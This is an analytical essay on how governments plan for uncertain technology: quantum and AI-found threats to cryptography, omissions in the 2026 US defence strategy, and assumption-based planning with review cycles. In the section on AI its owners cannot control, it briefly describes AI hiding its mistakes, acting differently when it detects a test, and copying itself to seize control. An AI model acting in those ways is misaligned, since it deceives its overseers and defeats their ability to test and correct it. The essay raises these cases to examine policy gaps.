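Mosca's inequality explains why people with such different forecasts could agree on what to do. If x is 10 and y is 8, anyone who expects the machine within 18 years, whether in 6 or in 17, should want to start immediately. Only someone confident that it will take longer, or never arrive, would have reason to delay, and even that person might accept the cost as insurance. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. That is a lot of money, but spending it unnecessarily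 would be much less regrettable than leaving the government's messages readable.

Governments avoided announcing a date for the threat, but their deadlines still imply assumptions about when it will arrive. A system that switches to quantum-resistant encryption at the end of 2030 and carries ten-year secrets is safe only if a quantum computer able to break the old encryption arrives after 2040. The British Ministry of Defence considers it a "good bet" that quantum computing will defeat many current algorithms by that year. If the computer arrives just after 2040, a system that switches at the end of 2035 can protect only secrets that last five years or less. If it arrives in 2035, even the system that switched in 2030 can protect only five-year secrets.

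### December 2026: the flaws came from mathematics

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other federal agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

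In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer US post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies are withholding their methods and have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

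Outsiders had to guess at the rest. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, inferred that the 256-bit elliptic curves used in a large share of secure connections are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might remain usable for a while longer. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA would be unlikely to call a new quantum method a significant threat without news of a much better quantum computer. Both inferences seem reasonable, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed them.

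If Valsorda is right, z in Mosca's inequality was the wrong quantity all along. Planners had counted the years until a quantum computer, when they should have counted the years until the first effective attack of any kind. If q is the chance of a quantum attack within some period, m is the chance of a mathematical one, and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{broken}) = 1 - (1 - q)(1 - m)$$

If q is 25%, which is within the range of the 2024 survey, and m is 20%, which is an invented figure, the chance is 40%. An official who considered only the quantum computer would have planned for a 25% risk instead of 40%.

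### Whether the strategies had named this route

The British defence review, the Ministry of Defence's 2040 paper and the White House strategy of August 2026 all treat quantum computing as the threat to encryption. Their passages on that threat don't mention AI finding new mathematics that could break encryption. Technical guidance had the same focus. NCSC's *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* starts from the quantum threat the agency had described in 2020.

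On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They had also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use. The White House published its strategy three weeks after this public warning, but the text may already have been through most of its approvals when the paper appeared.

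Cryptographers were familiar with mathematical surprises well before AI produced any. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for the American post-quantum standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A strategy could therefore have said that either a quantum computer or new mathematics might break current encryption, without predicting whether a person or an AI would find the mathematics. The drafters instead treated the quantum computer, which was easy to explain, as the only threat.

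### Design or luck

The hedge owes much of its success to its design. Replacing the mathematics that is vulnerable to a quantum attack also protects against any other attack on the same mathematics. The US standards agency, NIST, had run a public competition for years and published its first three standards in August 2024, so in December 2026 the NSA could tell people what to install. If governments had waited for proof that a quantum computer was near, they would have had no standards ready.

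How the discovery came about also supports the White House's argument that leadership brings warning, because American companies test their models' cryptographic skills before release and told the US government first. But Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. They also write that the weaknesses "have always existed", so a foreign agency could have found them earlier and kept quiet. British government codebreakers devised a form of RSA in 1973, four years before academics published it, and did not disclose this until 1997.

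Which mathematics failed was a matter of luck. NIST chose its new standards to resist quantum computers and the attacks that human experts could think of, and nobody had much experience of attacks by AI. The timing was fortunate too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its algorithms. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. If the same discovery had come in 2019, no finished standard would have been available to adopt.

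The hedge has also only partly worked. It protects messages sent after a system switches to post-quantum encryption, but most of the damage from stored traffic would come from messages sent earlier. If the attack is practical for a rich state, z has fallen close to zero for the affected algorithms, and every intercepted secret that still matters is at risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weakness is, responded to the news by bringing their plans forward by years. Britain, which learned of it through classified channels, called for urgent action but kept its dates. The companies may consider the danger closer, but the difference could equally arise because a young technology company can replace its software in months, while a health service with decades of old equipment cannot. The NCSC had already argued that haste causes its own failures, and a single date for both kinds of organisation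 would make little sense.

### If the new standards also proved weak

Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published a separate result about the new standards ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because it is very hard to find the grid point closest to a given position. To save time and space, the designers used grids with extra algebraic structure, which Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits.

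In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members Anthropic had briefed, explains why this is not yet a practical danger. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of steps grows roughly as

$$n^{\,c(k)\log_2 n}$$

where n is the size of each block of the grid, k is the number of blocks, and c(k) is a multiplier that rises with k. The standards fix n at 256, so this comes to 2 to the power 64c(k). If c(k) were 1, the attack would need about 2⁶⁴ steps, a number that ordinary supercomputers can manage, although quantum steps would cost far more. CIRG estimates that the real cost for even the smallest versions is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

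Nearly all the safety margin against this attack therefore comes from the multiplier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on this family of encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the multiplier. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions a second attack, slightly faster than before on ordinary computers, that builds on another mathematical result by OpenAI.

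Six months earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had spoken of moving to "something we know will be resistant to quantum computers", according to Infosecurity Europe's *Building a Quantum-Safe Security Posture*. The standards still resist every published practical attack, but "know" now looks too strong. CIRG still advises organisations to continue the move, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with a tiny fraction of the effort. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC gave the same advice.

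If the lattice standards failed, organisations would have to migrate again, and Mosca's inequality would apply to that migration with a new z. Spies could have stored messages under the new encryption just as they did under the old. As alternatives, NIST has standardised a signature scheme that does not use lattices and, in 2025, chose HQC, a reserve method for agreeing on keys that relies on error-correcting codes. Anthropic's work also strengthened the case for schemes built on lattices without the extra structure, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit.

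In the worst case, which Green allows for, no public-key method would remain secure. Computers would then need to share secret keys in advance, as embassies once did by courier. A thousand offices that wanted private links to one another would need 499,500 different keys. A defence ministry could perhaps manage that, but people could no longer shop safely at a website they had never visited.

### Swapping algorithms quickly

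The more general hedge is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system around it. It helps whether the threat is a quantum computer, a mathematical attack found by AI or a programming mistake, so planners don't need to guess which will come first. In Mosca's terms, agility shortens y for every future migration. If an algorithm fails without warning, an organisation that can replace it in three months will leak secrets for far less time than one that needs eight years.

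The first step is an inventory, since few large organisations know everywhere they use encryption. Programmers then move the encryption out of the main program and into a replaceable component, which the program calls when a message needs encrypting. A team from the Dutch research organisation TNO rewrote its code this way, and Vries (2025) reports that adding new algorithms was then "a piece of cake". He had also foreseen that a flaw in one of the new standards would force another migration. Large organisations will find this harder, because much of their equipment comes from suppliers and some of it cannot be updated.

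Agility cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, but hybrid encryption can, because it protects each message with two methods and an attacker must break both. If each method had a 20% chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 4%. But an AI system that is good at mathematics in general might break both, which could raise the chance to nearly 20%. A common hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM with one of the 256-bit elliptic curves that Valsorda suspects. If he is right, those connections now depend almost entirely on ML-KEM, and the elliptic curve failed as a backup in the same week that Anthropic reduced confidence in ML-KEM. CIRG therefore wants hybrids built on different mathematical foundations and more standards to choose from, even if that means some loss of speed.

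Flexibility also creates a risk. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using weak encryption from the 1990s, which the software still accepted for compatibility. An agile system needs a way to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones.

The NCSC made agility part of its migration advice on 3 December 2026. Its *Cryptographic agility* (2026) explains that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". But the main American, British and European deadlines so far concern the first replacement and do not specify how quickly an organisation should be able to make a second. A government could set such a limit, for example 90 days for a critical service, and check it with a drill in which engineers replace a working algorithm.

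## Silence: what it means when a document leaves a technology out

Governments that planned for quantum codebreaking missed the threat from new mathematics, but they did mention quantum computers. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, published on 23 January 2026, does not mention quantum technology, biotechnology, directed energy weapons or hypersonic missiles. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) It mentions AI once, in a passage on rebuilding the defence industry, as an example of the "new advances in technology" that should help American production.

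Readers had reason to expect the strategy to say more about technology. Congress requires it to cover major investments in technological innovation. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* reports that, before publication, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth discussed the strategy alongside faster work on AI and autonomy. DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026) counted more than 70 references to technology in the 2022 edition and more than 20 in the 2018 edition.

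### Six reasons for leaving something out

Silence has at least six possible causes. The text alone rarely reveals which one is at work, but each tends to leave traces elsewhere.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Officials put the material in a classified text | They confirm that such a text exists, or brief legislators on the subject in private |
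| Brevity | The drafters ran out of room | Equally important subjects are missing, and other short editions have the same gap |
| Deliberate priority | Leaders decided that the subject mattered less | Money, staff and senior attention move elsewhere |
| Delegation | Another document covers the subject | That document exists, and ideally the strategy refers to it |
| Political disagreement | Officials could not agree on wording, or feared how someone would react | Delays, leaked drafts with different wording, careful answers in public |
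| Ignorance | The drafters did not know enough to raise the subject | No trace of it in the department's other papers or its budget |

A single document can leave things out for different reasons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive an Update on the National Defense Strategy* (2026) records a hearing on 3 March at which the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, complained that Taiwan was missing and that there was almost nothing on the role of nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, answered that multiple audiences, including foreign partners, read such a document very carefully, and he called the approach "strong and clear, but quiet". This is a political reason for silence, and it is unusual to have it explained so well. On nuclear forces, he said that the department would do a deeper review, mostly at the classified level, and that these forces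 were "at the top of our priority list". If Colby's account is accurate, a reader who inferred neglect from the thin passage on nuclear weapons would have been wrong.

### Why AI is missing

Ignorance is the easiest cause to rule out. Colby had helped lead the work on the 2018 strategy, which refers to technology at least 20 times. On 9 January 2026, two weeks before the defence strategy came out, Hegseth signed a separate AI strategy for the whole department. In it, the Department of War (2026) predicts that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs" within a decade and orders the armed forces to become "AI-first".

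Low priority is also an unlikely explanation for the silence, because the AI strategy sets up seven projects, each under a single leader who must show progress every month. One develops AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also orders a budget review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

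Brevity does not explain much of the omission either. The public strategy has 34 pages, including photographs and blank pages, compared with about 11 in the 2018 text. It also had space to mention the President 47 times, by CSIS's count.

Secrecy may account for some of the missing detail. KCSI's commentary *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* attributes the public text's limited scope to a law that makes it only a summary of a classified strategy. Congress changed that rule in December 2022, so if the Pentagon followed the current law, the public text's omissions deserve more weight than many commentators give them. The AI strategy does have a classified annex, so some AI projects are certainly secret. But Hegseth had already announced his main aims for AI in an unclassified memo, so he had no reason to hide them when the defense strategy came out two weeks later.

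The evidence for secrecy was much clearer in 2016, when the Pentagon was preparing a new National Military Strategy, a document by the country's most senior military officer. The Federation of American Scientists' *HASC Favors Classified National Military Strategy* reports that a House committee wanted the strategy classified so that it could guide the services' investments. General Joseph Dunford, who then held the post, said in advance that it would be secret but promised to tell the public "the guts" of it, according to the Federation's *Next U.S. National Military Strategy to be Classified*. In 2026, by contrast, Pentagon spokespersons did not answer DefenseScoop's questions before it published its article.

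CSIS describes political disputes during the drafting but mentions none over AI. Military leaders reportedly objected to some of the larger changes, and internal debates about China during trade talks reportedly delayed publication.

The remaining explanation is delegation to a separate document, which fits AI best. Hegseth signed both the defence strategy and the AI strategy, and they share a slogan about replacing "utopian idealism" with hard-nosed realism. But neither refers to the other. If this was delegation, it was careless, because someone who read only the defence strategy would not learn that the AI strategy existed.

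A little arithmetic shows why evidence from outside the text matters so much. Let D mean that the Pentagon delegated the subject and L that it gave the subject low priority. Let S be the silence and M the AI memo. If the two clues are independent once the cause is known, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid S,M)}{P(L\mid S,M)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(S\mid D)}{P(S\mid L)}\times\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(M\mid L)}$$

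Suppose, using invented figures, that drafters leave AI out of a strategy 80% of the time when another document covers it, and 90% of the time when their leaders care little about it. The omission is then only slight evidence that leaders care little. Suppose also that a department writes a separate memo on AI 90% of the time when it has delegated the subject, and 10% of the time when it cares little about it. Starting from even odds, the memo alone would give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of delegation, and the omission lowers them to 8 to 1.

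The case is weaker for the other missing technologies. In November 2025, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, cut its list of critical technologies from 14 to six. The new list included quantum technology, directed energy, hypersonics and biomanufacturing, so the department had not forgotten them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists biotechnology programmes that the 2026 defence act put into law. But neither the list nor the programmes show what the Pentagon expects these technologies to do in a war, which a strategy could have explained.

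### What a word count can show

DefenseScoop's counts of references to technology are hard to compare across years. The 2018 strategy was short, so its 20 references come to nearly two a page. The Pentagon published the 2022 strategy in a single 80-page file with its reviews of nuclear and missile-defence policy, and DefenseScoop does not say whether its count of 70 covers the whole file. The rate fell to less than one reference a page if it does, but rose to about three if the count covers only the strategy. The 2026 strategy has a single mention, which is a large drop in either case.

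Word counts also miss anything that goes by another name. The 2026 strategy never uses the word "Taiwan", but it refers three times to a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Taiwan. Wicker recognised this as a way of discussing Taiwan without naming it. A search for "technology" misses the plans for counter-drone systems, cyber defences and Golden Dome, the President's proposed missile shield, all of which depend on advanced technology and very probably on some AI.

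A strategy's text also doesn't show where money and troops go. The Biden administration's 2022 strategy called climate change potentially catastrophic, and the Pentagon promised to consider it in all its policies. CSIS points out that the Pentagon's climate budget requests, by its own count, were between $3 billion and $5 billion a year, well under 1% of the defence budget. The 2026 strategy gives much more space to homeland and hemispheric defence than before, yet homeland missions occupied less than 1% of the available troops.

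Counting mentions of a technology is still an easy way to notice a change between editions of the same document. Few people would have asked why AI was missing if nobody had searched for the term. To find the cause, readers then have to look at budgets, staff and other papers.

### Whether the silence did any harm

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that leaving technology out of the strategy means giving up the race to innovate, because the document is supposed to set the priorities that guide investment and eventually determine which weapons the forces have. She also saw an "implicit bet" that the United States can out-produce China. She thinks the United States will lose that bet because China has more shipyards, more factories and a larger industrial workforce.

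The White House makes the opposing argument in the President's 2025 strategy, complaining that such documents become bloated because drafters fear that someone will see an omission as "a blind spot or a snub". The Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017) gives the complaint some independent support. It found that presidents' strategies had tended to present broad priorities without saying which were the highest. But it linked this to the strategies being public, and a shorter public document would have the same problem.

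The White House argument is a weak defence of the Pentagon's silence on technology. It mainly concerns regions and causes abroad, and the same White House strategy lists American leadership in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing standards among five core interests that the country would neglect "at our peril". The law requires the Pentagon's strategy to support the President's, and it is hard to see how it can do so while leaving out one of his five core interests, or at least the military side of it.

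The war with Iran tested both arguments. It began on 28 February, 36 days after the Pentagon published its strategy. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. So the Pentagon was using AI in war on a large scale within weeks of publishing a strategy that mentioned the technology only in connection with industry.

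This does not refute Pettyjohn. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, so the system reflects decisions made years earlier. If the 2026 silence weakens investment, the effects will show in the budgets of the next few years and in the weapons of the 2030s. But her argument depends on the public strategy steering the department, and the January memo was already steering its work on AI, with deadlines and monthly reports. Her warning is more worrying for technologies that had no such memo.

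The White House argument held up less well. Leaving things out is meant to concentrate effort on what remains, and the Pentagon had promised that "interventionism, endless wars, regime change, and nation building" would no longer distract it. It had also expected allies in the Middle East to take primary responsibility for dealing with Iran. At the March hearing, the senior Democrat, Jack Reed, called the strategy already obsolete in many respects. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)* likewise said that events had undermined it. Colby correctly replied to the senators that the strategy had always provided for military options against Iran, and he described it as "more of a heuristic or a framework". A framework that allows for a major war in a region where allies were meant to take the lead does not impose much focus.

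*Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy* (Colby, 2026) defended the document as an effort to "evaluate, sort, and prioritize". Critics doubt that it did. Wicker, who liked many of its priorities, said it did not explain what the new emphasis on the Western Hemisphere meant for forces or investment. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an expert at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, who argues that the Pentagon ranks the threats but still implies that the country can deal with all of them at once. Setting priorities means saying what will get less, and the strategy seldom does. One added sentence directing readers to the AI strategy could have met most of Pettyjohn's objection.

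### The missing risk: AI that its owners cannot control

A document can discuss AI at length and still omit an important danger. Most official texts on military AI describe what it will do for the armed forces or what an enemy might do with it. They say less about what could go wrong inside a government's own systems.

Three problems are easy to confuse. In an ordinary failure, the system performs its intended task incorrectly, for example by marking a school as a barracks. In misaligned behaviour, it pursues something its operators did not intend, such as hiding its mistakes because its training rewarded a clean record. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. Testing on realistic cases catches many ordinary failures but is much less reliable against misaligned behaviour, because a capable system may behave differently when it detects a test.

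Ordinary failure is already a practical concern. Newsweek reported that an American strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if the cause turns out to be an old database and a hurried officer, a strategy for an "AI-first" force should address such cases.

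Neither the President's 2025 national security strategy nor the Pentagon's 2026 defense strategy mentions a loss of control over AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy comes closer in one sentence, where the department writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Pentagon officials also use it to mean agreement between offices, and the surrounding sentences are about learning speed and adoption rates. The strategy does not define the word. If the department meant it in the technical sense, it accepted a serious risk in passing. Otherwise, its AI strategy also leaves that risk out.

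The memo's incentives are clearer than its vocabulary. It requires measurements of how fast projects deploy AI, but none of alignment. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Some of those requirements are probably pointless, but others might catch a dangerous fault, and a board whose job is to remove barriers has little reason to look for the useful ones.

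American officials were aware of the problem. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Hegseth cites in his memo, called for research on controlling AI and acknowledged that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told security agencies to ensure that the AI they field is "robust, steerable, controllable". The White House technology strategy of August 2026 named AGI as a source of new threats. Ignorance is therefore an implausible explanation for the earlier silence. Delegation and a reluctance to dwell on a danger that might slow adoption are both plausible.

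Hidden flaws in AI models are a matter for defence strategy when three million people use a handful of models, because one flaw could affect every command on the same day. That would change what the armed forces could do in a war. A strategy can reasonably leave separate, familiar faults to specialists. Nobody expects it to discuss engine failures in fighter aircraft, for example, because engineers and safety boards deal with them.

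British officials have been more open, though mostly outside their main security documents. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Five years later, the Government Office for Science included such a system in its Take-Off scenario. That scenario carries no policy weight, unlike the 2025 defence review, which has only one vague sentence on AGI.

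France's public debate on military AI has focused on weapons. The armed forces minister Florence Parly said in 2019 that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021, the ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted some autonomy under human command. China's most explicit official warning is in a civilian text. In September 2024, a national standards committee listed the risk that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This warning is blunter than anything in the American strategies of 2025 and early 2026, but it does not show what Chinese military planners assume about their own systems.

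France's position is roughly that a person must approve each strike. That rule protects against a machine that fires by itself, but less so against a system that gives the person misleading information. Approving a thousand targets in a day means approving one every 86 seconds. Many officers can share that work, but each still depends on what the software shows them.

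## Review dates, warning signs and the power to revise

A rule that a person must approve each strike depends on the assumption that the person can catch the software's mistakes. That assumption may hold in 2026 but no longer hold by 2030. A government will notice the change and respond in time only if it has written the assumption down, decided what evidence would show that it is failing, and given someone the job of acting on that evidence.

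### Planning from assumptions

Researchers at RAND developed a method for this around 1990, while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into one likely future, which made less sense once the Soviet bloc began to collapse. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from an existing plan and look for ways it could break. Their method has five steps:

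1. List the assumptions, meaning the claims about the future on which the plan depends.
2. Find those that carry the plan and could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Name signposts that would show each of these assumptions weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make a failure less likely, or more likely if the planners would welcome it.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the failure in case it comes anyway.

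Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps with the example of getting to a dinner date in an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour to lend you theirs is a hedging action.

The first step is harder than it looks because planners often don't know what they have assumed. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that his plans required the economic boom to continue. He was surprised but agreed to study a downturn, and the market fell before the company finished. The team gave a more useful warning in 1987, when it found that a proposed military doctrine took America's lead in long-range weapons for granted. The drafters revised the doctrine to address how the country would keep that lead.

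In the second step, an assumption counts as vulnerable if any plausible event would break it. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption would fail if the Soviet Union overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or the Soviet threat disappeared. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners would not have picked the last as the most plausible, yet it is what happened. They therefore advise against cutting unlikely failures from the list too early.

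There is fairly little evidence that the method works, because it is hard to count the surprises a plan avoided. The RAND team judged the method mainly by whether planners found it useful.

### One assumption about AI, worked through

Much military planning seems to depend on some version of the assumption that AI will assist commanders but not outperform them before 2035. This includes planning for the size of headquarters, the training of officers and the rules on human approval. AI companies could make the assumption false by improving their general-purpose models, without ever working on a military project.

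Signposts are the hardest part. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and difficult to fake. Royal Dutch/Shell had a good one in the 1980s, when it was considering a very expensive gas platform that cheap Soviet gas could have made unprofitable. Its planners listed people whose rise would signal an opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his adviser. The example shows how specific a signpost can be, but it is weak evidence that signposts work, because companies rarely publicise the ones that misled them.

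To check the AI assumption, a ministry could run war games in which an AI system working alone plays against experienced staff officers, with the same information and time. If the ministry treated 6 or more AI wins in 10 games as a warning, an AI only as good as the officers would trigger it 38% of the time by luck. Requiring 8 wins would reduce false alarms to about 5%, but the ministry would then have a more than even chance of missing an AI that wins 70% of its games on average. With 40 games and a threshold of 26 wins, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect the stronger AI about 80% of the time. A useful warning sign may need many more games than a ministry normally runs.

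A supplier could also fake good results by training its system on the test scenarios, and a rival could stage an impressive demonstration. The ministry would need secret scenarios and some evidence from ordinary work, such as whether officers who overrule the AI in exercises do worse than those who accept its advice.

Dewar and colleagues also offer a test for deciding what to do now. An action can wait if a warning will come early enough to complete it, or if planners can complete it quickly after the assumption fails. Their test can include the time a government takes to notice. Let w be the years between the first visible sign and the failure, c the longest wait before someone checks the signpost, r the time needed to agree on a response, and a the time needed to carry it out. Waiting for the signpost is safe if

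$$c + r + a \le w$$

Suppose the first sign appears two years before AI outperforms commanders, officials check every three months, and they need six months to agree. Any action that takes longer than 15 months must start before the sign appears. The times in the next table are invented, but I think they fairly indicate the differences.

| Action | Purpose | Time needed | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
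| Replace the planning software | Hedging | 6 months | Yes |
| Write rules on when AI may issue orders | Hedging | 18 months | No |
| Train headquarters to work without the AI | Hedging | 2 years | No |
| Agree limits on military AI with rivals | Shaping | Many years, if ever | No |
| Change how officers train and gain promotion | Hedging | 10 years | No |

If officials checked only every four years, nothing could safely wait, because the assumption might fail two years before anyone looked.

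### Australia's ten years of warning

Australia has already had to abandon such an assumption. From the 1970s, its planners assumed that no country in the region could mount a major attack without years of visible preparation. In a 1986 review for the government, the strategist Paul Dibb estimated that a regional power would need at least ten years to build the necessary forces. Australia could therefore keep a fairly small force in peacetime and expand it when signs of such preparation appeared. This was a reasonable way for a large island far from the great powers to save money.

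The assumption supported decisions about force size, readiness and ammunition stocks. It weakened as China built a modern navy and, from 2013, artificial islands in the South China Sea, where it later installed missiles. Australia's 2016 defence white paper still called an attack on the country's territory by another state a remote prospect. In 2017, Dibb and another former senior defence official, Richard Brabin-Smith, argued publicly that warning times were shrinking and that Australia should prepare to expand its forces.

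The government agreed in its *2020 Defence Strategic Update*, published that July, writing that the ten-year assumption was "no longer an appropriate basis for defence planning". It still considered a major war in the region unlikely, but less remote than before. The accompanying plan provided A$270 billion over ten years for equipment, including long-range missiles.

Analysts could see that the assumption had failed largely because it included a number. They could compare ten years with the speed of Chinese shipbuilding, whereas a statement that Australia's surroundings were "favourable" would have been hard to disprove. Dibb could also return to his own estimate three decades later and judge it inadequate. But planners do not seem to have published a signpost that would oblige them to drop the assumption, such as a rival basing long-range bombers within reach of Australia, so each new Chinese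 ship or runway added to the debate without forcing a decision.

The government corrected its written position about seven years after the island-building began and less than three years after Dibb's public warning. It took longer to change how it planned. In 2023, an independent review led by a former defence chief, Angus Houston, and a former defence minister, Stephen Smith, recommended a new national defence strategy every two years. Full white papers had previously appeared three to eleven years apart, with occasional updates in between. The review also divided planning into three periods, 2023–25, 2026–30, and 2031 onwards. The government published the first strategy under the new system in April 2024.

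New equipment will take longest. Australia expects its first nuclear-powered submarines in the early 2030s, about 20 years after China's first artificial islands appeared. The old plan was flawed regardless of what China did, because even an accurate ten-year warning comes too late if a submarine takes more than ten years to order and build. Planners could have found this flaw by comparing the warning time they assumed with their own procurement schedules.

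Governments would probably get less warning of advances in AI than of a naval buildup. Analysts can count ships under construction in satellite images, and the ships take years to finish. But a company can train an AI model in an ordinary-looking data centre and distribute it in a day.

### Review cycles and the speed of AI

Most governments review their strategies on a political timetable. The Pentagon must produce a defence strategy every four years, and British reviews in 2010, 2015, 2021 and 2025 all followed general elections, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted much of Britain's 2023 update. A fixed cycle makes governments review their strategies even when they don't want to, but the timing of an election has nothing to do with whether an assumption about AI has failed.

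AI can change a great deal in the two to five years between reviews. The METR figures cited earlier imply that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every three months. At that pace, a two-year cycle covers nearly eight doublings and a five-year cycle nearly twenty. The trend may not last that long, but a strategy's drafters can't assume it will stop when they publish. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, puts the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. On the normal schedule, the next American defence strategy would come out more than a year after that date.

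Britain's Strategic Defence Review deliberately does not set a final design for the armed forces to reach by a fixed date. This is sensible under deep uncertainty, because a detailed design for 2035 would almost certainly be wrong. It also makes failure harder to spot, because there is no planned end state against which to measure delays. The approach depends on regular decisions about what to buy next. Ministers promised those decisions in a defence investment plan by autumn 2025 but missed the deadline.

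In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy pressed for more frequent reporting. It asked for annual updates on the commitments in the 2025 strategy and related plans, starting with the government's reply, and for a published list naming the minister responsible for each commitment. The committee had particular reason to ask about technology, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had declined to send a minister to its inquiry.

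The government's reply, published in June, was polite and rather evasive. Ministers said they had assigned each objective to a lead department, which reports periodically within government. They offered the committee public sessions, and confidential ones where appropriate, and said they would continue to give Parliament an annual statement on resilience. They did not promise, in response to these recommendations, an annual update on the whole strategy or a public list of names.

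Even the full annual update would have covered commitments rather than assumptions. The government could deliver every promised data centre on time while its view of what AI can do went out of date. In January 2026, the committee held a private event at which experts and former diplomats challenged the assumptions about Russia in the main British strategy documents. A similar event every six months could test the government's assumptions about AI and would cost very little.

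Parliamentary scrutiny is also slow. The committee launched its inquiry in June 2025, the month the strategy appeared, and received the government's reply almost a year later. In the meantime, the United States published a new national security strategy, by which time the committee had gathered most of its evidence. The United States also went to war with Iran before the reply arrived.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

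The U.S. Congress has come closer to creating a regular check on assumptions about AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the defence act for 2026, required the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Pentagon's second most senior civilian and the country's second most senior military officer lead it together. Its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials in charge of procurement, research, intelligence and the budget, so it is senior enough to change plans.

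The committee's duties cover much of what the worked example would require. The committee must forecast, over several time horizons, which technologies could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. It must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones and develop defences against their use by adversaries. It must also study how advanced AI would affect future commanders, including whether people could override it. The law requires a meeting at least every three months and a public report by 31 January 2027, with a classified annex if needed. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

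The law does not require anyone to set signposts or revise a plan when an assumption fails. U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), the bill that proposed the body, put AGI in the body's name. Congress removed the term from the name but kept it in the remit, and Lawfare points out that the statute does not define it. Members could therefore disagree about whether AGI had arrived even if they agreed on every test result.

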